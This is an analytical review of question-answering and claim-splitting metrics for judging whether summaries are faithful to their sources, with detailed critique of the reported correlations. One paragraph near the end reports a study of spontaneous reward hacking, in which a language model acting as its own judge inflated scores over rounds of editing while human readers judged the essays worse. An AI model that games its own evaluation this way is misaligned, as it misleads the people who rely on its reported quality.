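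Cattan and colleagues mention two other gaps. Their parser doesn't separate adjectives from nouns, so if a summary calls John's red car blue, one pair covers both the car and its colour. The pairs also don't record how events are connected, so "John missed the train and arrived late" yields the same pairs as "John arrived late and missed the train", although cause and effect are reversed.

### The measles summary

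The paper's main example is a news article about Gareth Colfer-Williams, who died in Swansea during a measles epidemic. Tests confirmed that he had measles, but a post-mortem examination could not establish whether it had killed him. An inquest was due to open the following Tuesday. The machine summary makes three mistakes: it states that he died of measles, that the examination failed to show how he caught the disease, and that the inquest has already opened.

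| Predicate | Question | Answer | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| died | Who died? | a man | Yes |
| died | How did someone die? | from measles | No |
| failed | What failed to do something? | a post-mortem examination | Yes |
| failed | What did something fail to do? | establish how he got the illness | No |
| got | Who got something? | a man | Yes |
| got | What did someone get? | measles | Yes |
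| opened | What has been opened? | an inquest into the death | No |
| establish | What didn't establish something? | a post-mortem examination | Yes |
| establish | What didn't something establish? | how he got the illness | No |
| examination | Who was examined? | a man who died of measles | Yes |
| examination | When was someone examined? | post-mortem | Yes |
| examination | Why was someone examined? | to establish how he got the illness | No |

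The source supports seven of the 12 pairs, for a score of 0.58. Q², the older question-based metric that compares answers by entailment, scores the same summary 1/5, or 0.20. It rejects the true phrase "a man" because the question is "Who died of measles?", and it rejects the post-mortem examination and the illness for similar reasons. It accepts only "an inquest", from a question that wrongly assumes that the man died of measles and that the inquest has opened.

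Splitting the summary into short claims also gives a score of 1/5, because the researchers found support for only one of GPT-4o's five claims, that a post-mortem examination took place. They argue that rejecting "The man died of measles" doesn't show whether the death or its cause is wrong, while the question-answer pairs separate the two. They are right, but anyone who has the article can quickly find out which is wrong, so the pairs have little practical advantage over claims in this case.

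The higher score may not be more accurate. Three of the five rejected pairs contain the same phrase, "how he got the illness", and counting that error once would raise the score to 7/10. The annotators also accepted "a man who died of measles" as the person examined, although they rejected measles as the cause of death. Rejecting that answer too would lower the score to 6/12. The score depends on how finely the parser divides each part of the sentence and how strictly people read long answers.

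### Labels from crowdworkers

Cattan and colleagues tested whether people can label such pairs reliably, using 74 CLIFF summaries of XSum articles, about three dozen machine-written biographies and 41 answers from search engines that cite their sources. These yielded 3,098 pairs, 693 of them from CLIFF. Three trained crowdworkers labelled each pair, and the majority label was final. The workers first checked whether the source contained the answer. If it didn't, every pair with that answer counted as unsupported, and they judged only the remaining pairs in full.

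Agreement between workers, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.72 on the CLIFF summaries, 0.67 on the search answers and nearly 0.8 on the biographies. The original word-level labels for XSum summaries in *CLIFF* (2021) had a kappa of 0.35. Cattan and colleagues attribute the difference to having workers assess one small assertion at a time.

The crowdworkers had the easier task, though. The two CLIFF annotators had to mark where each error began and ended and sort what they marked into three categories, including one for facts missing from the article but confirmed by Wikipedia. The crowdworkers only had to choose between two labels for each ready-made pair. Another annotator had already removed nonsensical pairs, such as "Where did someone militantise?", which the parser had derived from the noun "militants". An easier task makes labels easier to collect,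 but the higher agreement doesn't show that questions are better than short statements of the same size.

For 27% of predicates, the source supported some pairs but not others. In those cases, a single verdict on the whole event would not have shown which part was wrong. The other 73% include predicates with no errors, so 27% understates how often the pairs help locate an error when there is one.

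Judging every relation also made people more thorough. The crowdworkers found unsupported pairs in 10 of the 74 summaries that CLIFF's annotators had marked as fully supported. Cattan and colleagues reviewed these 10 and judged that seven contained errors, two were debatable and one was correct. One of the seven describes talks meant "to broker" a cessation of hostilities in Syria, but the article describes channels meant to sustain one.

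Zhang and colleagues extended their study of averaging from whole summaries to single sentences and found similar oversights. They had language models judge the separate claims within sentences that people had already labelled. The human labels followed the average of those judgments more closely than the lowest one, for every model and both collections tested. A manual check confirmed that people had accepted some sentences that contained unsupported claims.

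### Agreement with human preferences

Cattan and colleagues also tested whether the share of supported pairs works as an overall score. They showed annotators two summaries of the same article and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, which was more consistent with it. They calculated the Spearman correlation between these preferences and the difference in the two summaries' scores.

| Method | Who judged the pairs or words | 37 pairs of summaries | 16 pairs of biographies |
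|---|---|---|---|
| QASemConsistency | People | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| QASemConsistency | GPT-4o | 0.54 | Not significant |
| Q² | Apparently its own models | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| CLIFF's word-level labels | People | 0.11 | Not applicable |

The main comparison on summaries, 0.73 against 0.20, is uneven because the first figure relies on human labels for every pair, while Q² seems to have run automatically. In the measles example, Q²'s labels record whether its own answer from the source matched the summary's phrase. Much of the gap could therefore come from replacing a QA model with people.

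GPT-4o's 0.54 is a fairer comparison with Q²'s 0.20, although GPT-4o too is much stronger than the models in Q². The sample is also small. If GPT-4o's figure covers all 37 pairs, the usual 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.26 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from −0.13 to 0.49 for Q². The new method probably does better on these summaries, but how much better is very uncertain.

The comparison with CLIFF's labels (0.73 against 0.11) is better evidence for small relations because people supplied both sets. Marking words can exaggerate an error. In the measles summary, for example, CLIFF's annotators marked "how he got the illness" as unsupported, although the man did have the illness.

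On the biographies, Q² had the highest correlation, and claim splitting had a correlation of 0.67. With only 16 pairs, the interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.93 for Q² and from 0.33 to 0.89 for QASemConsistency. Cattan and colleagues acknowledge that these results can't show which method is better.

### How well models judge the pairs

On the test half of the data, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 75.7% on the CLIFF pairs, 82.4% on the biographies and 79.2% on the search answers. The best open model on CLIFF, Gemma 2 27B, reached 72.3%, and the much smaller trained checker MiniCheck reached 70.4%. The biographies were easier partly because they contain many simple "is" statements. GPT-4o scored 89% on those, compared with 81% on the other pairs.

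These results are well above chance, but the CLIFF figure is low for someone checking a single summary. A CLIFF summary yields about nine pairs, so if GPT-4o is wrong equally often about supported and unsupported pairs, a reader will see about two wrong verdicts per summary. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

An average can also hide different kinds of failure. The first version of *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (2024) gives precision and recall for finding unsupported pairs. On CLIFF, 83.0% of the pairs that Gemma 2 9B flagged were unsupported, but it missed most of the unsupported pairs, finding only 39.7% of them. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters found 93.2%, but its precision was 46.7%, so more than half of its warnings were false alarms.

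All these tests used pairs that a person had cleaned. A fully automatic version would have to handle the parser's mistakes. One summary states that police arrested a man after someone was found dead at a house in Cambridgeshire, and the parser took the house to be the place of the arrest. If a judge correctly rejected this pair, the method would report an error that isn't in the summary. Cattan and colleagues compared different judges on the same pairs, but did not compare the method with the simple word lookup that beat QuestEval and QAFactEval at localisation.

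One experiment tested the effect of the question format. A small language model, Gemma 2 2B, rewrote the pairs as statements, turning "Who ate something? John" into "John ate something". When Gemma 2 9B judged these statements instead of the pairs, its balanced accuracy fell by 6.3 points on CLIFF, 3.3 on the biographies and 3.7 on the search answers.

Cattan and colleagues suggest that a pair is easier to judge because it separates the predicate from the argument, and because a word such as "where" shows the argument's role. But a model with only 2 billion parameters may have garbled some of the statements, which would also lower accuracy. The researchers themselves advised their human annotators to turn each pair into a statement before judging it. Statements written by people, or by a stronger model, would allow a better test.

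### Splitting a summary into claims

The main rival to small question-answer pairs is to split a text into short claims and check each one. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the best-known version. They define an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. If A is the list of atomic facts in a text and C is a trusted source, the score is

f = (1 / |A|) × Σ I[ C supports a ], summed over every a in A

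where I is 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it does not. QASemConsistency uses the same formula with pairs in place of facts, and divides each sentence into 6.3 pairs on average, compared with 4.1 claims. Min and colleagues state openly that their formula gives every fact equal weight. The pairs have the same limitation. In the measles summary, the fact that the examination was post-mortem counts as much as the cause of death.

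Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* that claims and question-answer pairs are both too vague to show which detail is wrong. In their example, police investigated Philips and allowed it to continue trading, but according to the summary they ordered Amazon to stop operating. Rejecting that claim doesn't show whether the company, the police or the order is wrong. A question-answer pair can be just as unclear. One pair gives "Following Amazon's record number of sales" as the time of the investigation, but the company is wrong and the article doesn't mention record sales.

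They propose having a language model describe each error in a separate sentence. On their benchmark of 1,405 news summaries, models that reasoned step by step and then listed the errors averaged an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.55 when the same models first split the summary into claims. Most of that difference comes from one of the four models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 0.57 without splitting and 0.42 with it. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other. The study did not test question-answer pairs.

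Another approach keeps related details in one claim but labels each part. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) represents a claim as a subject, a relation and an object, with optional qualifiers such as a date. For example, the statement that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments, becomes one core fact with two qualifiers. The judge sees the whole claim and identifies which part is wrong. This would keep Leeds and the tunnel in the same claim, whereas separate question-answer pairs split them.

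Liu and colleagues compared their scores with human scores for 157 biographies. With their main model, the average error was 0.082 when the core facts and qualifiers counted separately and 0.092 when each claim passed or failed as a whole. Counting repeated parts only once also reduced the error from 0.085 to 0.082. The same correction might help QASemConsistency, since one repeated phrase made three of the measles summary's pairs fail.

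Splitting did not help, however, when the task was a yes-or-no verdict on a short claim. On a set of claims supplied with evidence, the same model had an F1 of 86.2 when it judged each claim whole and 85.9 when it used the qualifiers. With a smaller model, F1 fell from 87.6 to 83.5. Liu and colleagues explain that wrongly rejecting one part is enough to make the whole claim fail.

Whether splitting helps also depends on the kind of error the judge has to detect. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared judging answers to questions claim by claim with judging them whole. Splitting raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3.3 points, depending on the judge, when the wrong answers were common misconceptions that contradicted the reference. Checking a summary's faithfulness is closer to this case. Splitting lowered accuracy by up to 15.5 points when the judge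 had to detect answers that were correct but incomplete, because checking each claim doesn't reveal what the answer omits.

Systems also differ in how they combine the verdicts. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) checks each claim with a small entailment model and flags the whole text if the source clearly contradicts any of them. QASemConsistency averages its verdicts, as the older question-answering metrics do.

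### What remains of the question format

QASemConsistency largely adopts the entailment approach that Kamoi and colleagues argued for. An entailment judgment decides every verdict, so no model answers a question from the source and no formula compares two answers. The question isolates one relation and shows which role its answer plays.

The question-answer format still has some value for people, who can read the pairs without training in linguistics. Entailment over grammatical links, as in DAE, also checks single relations, but Cattan and colleagues point out that annotators would find such links hard to judge. But most of the measured benefits, including the high agreement and the ability to tell right from wrong within an event, could come from the small size of the units. Only the experiment with rewritten statements isolates the effect of asking a question, and it used one judge and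 a weak rewriter.

Dropping the answer from the source also means the reader no longer sees a possible correction. QAGS compares "15 million pounds" in the summary with "12 million pounds" in the article. QASemConsistency only marks "15 million pounds" as unsupported, so the reader has to find the article's figure.

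## Language-model versions and the use of answers to revise summaries

*LongSumEval*, released in April 2026, uses a language model to write questions and answer them. It returns the source's answers and turns mismatched answers into instructions for revising the summary, whereas QASemConsistency leaves the correction to the reader.

### How LongSumEval works

Like QuestEval, the system has one score for coverage and one for faithfulness, which it calls consistency. For coverage, the model writes 6 to 12 questions about the document and tries to answer them from the summary. The score is the share it can answer. The consistency score takes four steps:

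1. The model writes 4 to 10 questions about the summary, each with the summary's answer. The prompt asks for "how" and "why" questions as well as questions about names, dates and places.
2. The model answers the same questions from the document, or returns "unanswerable".
3. A program measures how similar the two answers are, by exact or partial match, by word overlap (ROUGE-1 F1), or by comparing numerical representations of their meaning (cosine similarity).
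4. Any similarity that does not exceed a threshold τ, normally 0.6, counts as 0, and the program averages the results.

With N questions and a similarity of sᵢ for question i, the score is

Consistency = (1 / N) × Σ I[ sᵢ > τ ] × sᵢ

where I is 1 if the similarity exceeds the threshold and 0 if it does not. Each pair of answers that fails becomes feedback. The revision prompt lists the question with the document's answer, labelled as correct, and tells the model to make the summary agree with it. The model also receives the document and the current summary.

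This procedure could miss the only error in the Leeds summary. "15 million pounds" and "12 million pounds" have a word overlap of 0.67, which is above 0.6, so the program would accept the false cost and issue no correction. The revision experiments used word overlap, but partial matching might catch the error. If partial matching divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both answers, the two costs score 0.50 and fail. However, "Leeds council" and "The council of Leeds" also score 0.50 and fail, unless the program drops "the".

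Inherited errors, the false details carried over from the summary into a question, could also produce harmful feedback. For example, the document has no answer to "When did Leeds council approve a bridge costing 15 million pounds?" The feedback would then give "unanswerable" as the correct answer, even though the summary's date, "Tuesday", is right. A model that followed this feedback literally would delete the date. A capable model might notice the problem because it can read the document, but the paper does not test this.

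### Agreement with human ratings

*LongSumEval* has a Kendall correlation of 0.683 with human ratings of consistency on SummEval when it uses Linkbricks-V6-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and exact or partial matching. QuestEval's correlation in the same test is 0.567, which is higher than the 0.483 that LongSumEval reaches with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On government reports, the correlations are 0.030 for LongSumEval with the larger model and −0.182 for QuestEval.

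These figures almost certainly describe rankings of summarisation systems, not of single summaries. The paper lists 23 systems for SummEval, but the human ratings cover only 16, as *HaRiM+* (2022) notes. Those 16 systems form 120 pairs. QuestEval's 0.567 means that it orders 94 pairs correctly, and LongSumEval's 0.683, or 82/120, means that it orders 101 correctly. Moving one system seven places in the ranking could account for the seven-pair difference.

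The government reports have summaries from 12 systems, which form 66 pairs. The results on these reports, 0.030 and −0.182, equal 2/66 and −12/66. With so few systems, a metric that scored at random would typically get a result about 0.22 away from zero, so neither result is distinguishable from chance.

System rankings are useful for choosing a summariser. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) prefers Kendall's correlation because people mostly use metrics to decide which of two systems is better. But system-level correlations are not comparable with the summary-level correlations that earlier studies report, and LongSumEval's results mix the two. The ratings collected for QAGS cover one system per dataset, so correlations with them can only be computed across summaries.

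In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tried a simpler method on the same data, asking the same 32-billion-parameter model to rate each summary's accuracy directly from 1 to 5, with a short explanation. They also tested the trained version of SummaC, the entailment method from 2021. The second column of the table is inferred from the values and the datasets.

| Dataset | What the correlation ranks | QuestEval | LongSumEval | SummaC | Direct rating |
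|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 16 systems | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| arXiv papers | 12 systems | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Government reports | 12 systems | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Patents | 5 systems | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| CNN/DailyMail, rated for QAGS | 235 summaries | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| XSum, rated for QAGS | 239 summaries | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
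| Reddit posts | Single summaries | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The last three rows use far more data than the others. In those rows, LongSumEval clearly beats QuestEval only on CNN/DailyMail, and it does worse than SummaC and direct rating in all three. On the two news datasets, asking the model for a rating gives a correlation two to three times as high as having it write and answer questions. Ties may explain some of that gap, because many summaries share the top human score and this version of Kendall's correlation favours a coarse scale that also has ties. But SummaC's scores are not coarse, and they also correlate much better with human scores than LongSumEval's do.

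QuestEval's result on the CNN/DailyMail summaries is lower than expected. Fabbri and colleagues measured a Pearson correlation of 0.51 for it on the same ratings. For normally distributed data, that would correspond to a Kendall correlation of about 0.34, twice the value in the table. On XSum, QuestEval's developers reported a Pearson correlation of 0.29, which converts to a Kendall correlation of 0.19 and matches the table. LongSumEval's lead on CNN/DailyMail could therefore be partly due to how the researchers ran QuestEval.

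The system-level results also vary greatly with small changes in settings. On the arXiv papers, asking for 3 to 5 questions instead of 5 to 7 lowers the correlation from 0.424 to 0.121 if the program compares answers by exact or partial match. If it uses cosine similarity, the same change raises the correlation from 0.412 to 0.576. These opposite effects have no obvious cause, and with 12 systems, chance is the most likely explanation.

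The claim to handle very long documents also needs correcting. The paper lists an average length of 27,631 words for the government reports, but it also lists an average of 105 words for the one-sentence XSum summaries. These figures are probably character counts, in which case the reports average under 5,000 words and the news articles a few hundred.

### A human check of the questions and answers

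Three evaluators checked 450 questions and 390 answers from the larger model. They found that 98% of the questions were answerable from the document and 92% asked for key information, but only 60% of the question sets covered every key point a summary should include. About a quarter of the answers were "no answer", and one in eight of those was wrong because the information was available. Of the remaining answers, 99% were consistent with the document.

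That comes to about 12 missed answers and three false ones, or 4% of the total. In the QAGS sample, 32.5% of the answers from the source were wrong. The samples differ, but this is a large improvement in the step that did most to make the older questions and answers misleading. The evaluators returned 90 responses with five questions each, but if all three rated the same sets, they saw only 150 different questions.

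The check provides little evidence about inherited errors. The evaluators judged whether the questions asked about important content in the document, which suits questions written from the document to measure coverage. The paper does not mention any false summaries in the sample. Questions that repeat an invented detail usually have no answer in the document, so if 98% of the questions were answerable, few of them can have repeated one.

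The source of the answers is less clear. The evaluators accepted about 22% of all answers as justified "no answer" responses, which could not happen if the model was answering those same questions from the document. The model may have been answering them from the summaries, or the answers may belong to other questions, written from summaries. Even if they do, the evaluators would have marked "no answer" as correct for a question with an inherited error, although that answer makes a true phrase look false. They could have detected this problem only by comparing each mismatch with the words that were actually wrong in the summary.

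### Other language-model versions

*SummEQuAL* (Liu, Shi and Lipani, 2024), an earlier metric of the same kind as LongSumEval, uses a language model to compare summary and source in both directions, as QuestEval does. Its reported Pearson correlation with SummEval's consistency ratings is 19.7% higher than QuestEval's. If that is a relative gain over QuestEval's published 0.42, SummEQuAL's correlation is about 0.50 at the level of single summaries.

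Some current uses take the questions from the source, although a test of faithfulness should take them from the summary. *Leveraging Weighted Syntactic and Semantic Context Assessment Summary (wSSAS) Towards Text Categorization* (2026) uses a metric called QAG, in which a model writes up to five closed questions from the source and checks whether the summary answers them correctly. The paper calls this a "polygraph test" for factual consistency. The metric can detect when a summary gets one of the facts in those questions wrong, but not when it adds an invented fact.

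A third design uses the same questions for every summary. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a language model write a fixed list of questions about qualities such as accuracy and attribution, and score each summary from 1 to 10 on every question. A small network, trained on English examples with human labels, turns the scores into a verdict. On news summaries in eight other languages, the method averaged 74.9% balanced accuracy, compared with 70.1% when the same model gave its verdict directly.

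The questions probably account for less than half of that gain. RocketEval, an existing method that also uses a checklist, reached 72.0% in the same test, and Sheth and colleagues' method had the added advantage of labelled English data. Fixed questions can't inherit a summary's errors because they aren't based on it. But a low mark for "accuracy" doesn't show readers which fact is wrong, which was the main benefit QAGS and its successors were meant to offer.

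### From training rewards to written corrections

Researchers were using question answering to improve summaries well before *LongSumEval*. *Answers Unite!*, the 2019 paper behind SummaQA, used QA scores as rewards in training a summariser. A year later, according to *LongSumEval*, *Multi-Fact Correction in Abstractive Text Summarization* used QA models to find and replace inconsistent names in finished summaries. By 2023, training work had moved towards other signals. *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning* (2023) trained summarisers on feedback from factuality metrics in general, and *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) used an entailment model.

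LongSumEval revises summaries without any training. It scores a summary for coverage and factual consistency, puts the feedback into a prompt, and repeats until both scores pass their thresholds or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. If coverage is too low, the model receives the questions that the summary doesn't answer. It receives factual corrections only once coverage is high enough, so if a summary has both faults, the model adds new material before it corrects existing errors. The paper's discussion recommends the opposite order, because adding material can introduce errors.

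The table gives the average consistency scores before and after revision. A summary counts as low-scoring if its consistency was below 0.73.

| Dataset | All summaries | Change | Low-scoring summaries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.820 to 0.875 | +6.7% | 0.582 to 0.858 | +47.4% |
| CNN | 0.757 to 0.807 | +6.6% | 0.561 to 0.762 | +35.8% |
| Daily Mail | 0.785 to 0.786 | +0.1% | 0.566 to 0.766 | +35.3% |
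| arXiv papers | 0.778 to 0.732 | −5.9% | 0.538 to 0.691 | +28.4% |
| PubMed papers | 0.762 to 0.796 | +4.5% | 0.518 to 0.752 | +45.2% |

The same metric guided the revisions and measured the large improvements on low-scoring summaries, and nobody checked the revised summaries by hand. The problem is worst for coverage, where summaries that started below 0.60 improved by 64% to 84%. Coverage questions depend only on the document, and the researchers set the model to give nearly the same output every time. The metric therefore probably scored each revised summary on the same questions that the model had been prompted to answer when revising it.

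An earlier experiment with essays shows that a model's scores can drift far from human judgment in such a loop. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge over five rounds of editing. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the essays had got worse by the last round. The gap was smaller with GPT-4. It was no longer statistically significant when author and judge saw different amounts of the earlier exchange. LongSumEval may avoid the worst of this drift because its scoring prompts contain no earlier rounds, and because judging factual accuracy depends less on taste than judging essays does. Confirming this would require human ratings of the revised summaries.

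Low scores would also rise by chance after revision. A consistency score is based on only a few questions, and with five questions, a single mismatch lowers the score by 0.20. Some summaries fall below 0.73 because the model happened to generate awkward questions. When the wording changes, the model generates different questions, so these summaries will tend to score closer to the average even if the revision fixed nothing.

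The Daily Mail results fit this explanation. The low-scoring summaries gained 0.200 on average, but the average for all summaries rose by only 0.001. If both figures come from the same revisions, the other summaries must have lost nearly as much in total as the low-scoring ones gained. Scores with a large random part would produce this pattern, but so would real repairs to the bad summaries combined with new errors in the good ones. Scoring light paraphrases of the unrevised summaries would show how much of the gain is due to chance.

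The paper claims that its feedback works much better than asking a model in general terms to criticise and improve its own text. But it compares each summary only with its own revision, so the results can't show whether the questions and answers helped more than a plain request to check the facts.

Nguyen and colleagues did have people judge revised summaries, but their method did not generate questions. The model's ratings and short explanations guided the revisions, and evaluators compared the old and new versions of about 90 summaries without knowing which was which. They preferred the new version for coverage in 97% of cases, for accuracy in 62% and for clarity in 46%. The paper gives the number of evaluators as three in one place and 29 in another. Revision can thus produce summaries that people prefer, mostly because they contain more, but the evidence that it improves accuracy is weaker.

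### Whether the answers help people find errors

No published study appears to have tested whether people find errors in summaries faster or more accurately when they can see a metric's questions and answers. The closest evidence comes from translation. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to decide whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 information were safe to share. Each person judged 20 translations, first alone and then with one of four kinds of help:

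| Help | Correct decisions | Right decisions changed to wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |
| Translation back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Language model's explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% |

People made significantly better decisions with the question-answer tables than with explanations or highlights. The tables were not significantly better than translating the Spanish back into English, which improved on people's unaided decisions by 18.7%, compared with 16.1% for the tables. People rated the tables highest for trust.

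These results may not carry over to summaries. Participants couldn't read the highlighted Spanish text, while someone checking a summary can read a highlighted phrase and look it up. The questions came from the English original, so they could not repeat a translation error, whereas QAGS and its successors generate questions from the summary being checked. Ki and colleagues also found that, with most kinds of help, people recognised good translations more reliably than bad ones, but for a faithfulness check it matters more to spot bad summaries.

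Help from a model can also make people less critical. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against documents using the document alone, retrieved passages, or help from a language model. Those helped by the language model trusted the AI more and accepted more of its answers. Matching answers from a metric could make someone checking a summary less critical too, particularly if none of the metric's questions covered a false claim in it.

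There is good evidence that people find more errors in summaries when a tool highlights the relevant sentences in the source and suggests edits. *GenAudit* (2024) describes such a tool. Four people, the best of 23 candidates, had three minutes to find the errors in each news summary, including some that the researchers had planted. They found 79.4% of the errors with the tool and 62.2% without it. The tool didn't show them any questions, but repeating the experiment with a metric's questions and answers in place of the highlights would directly test whether those help.
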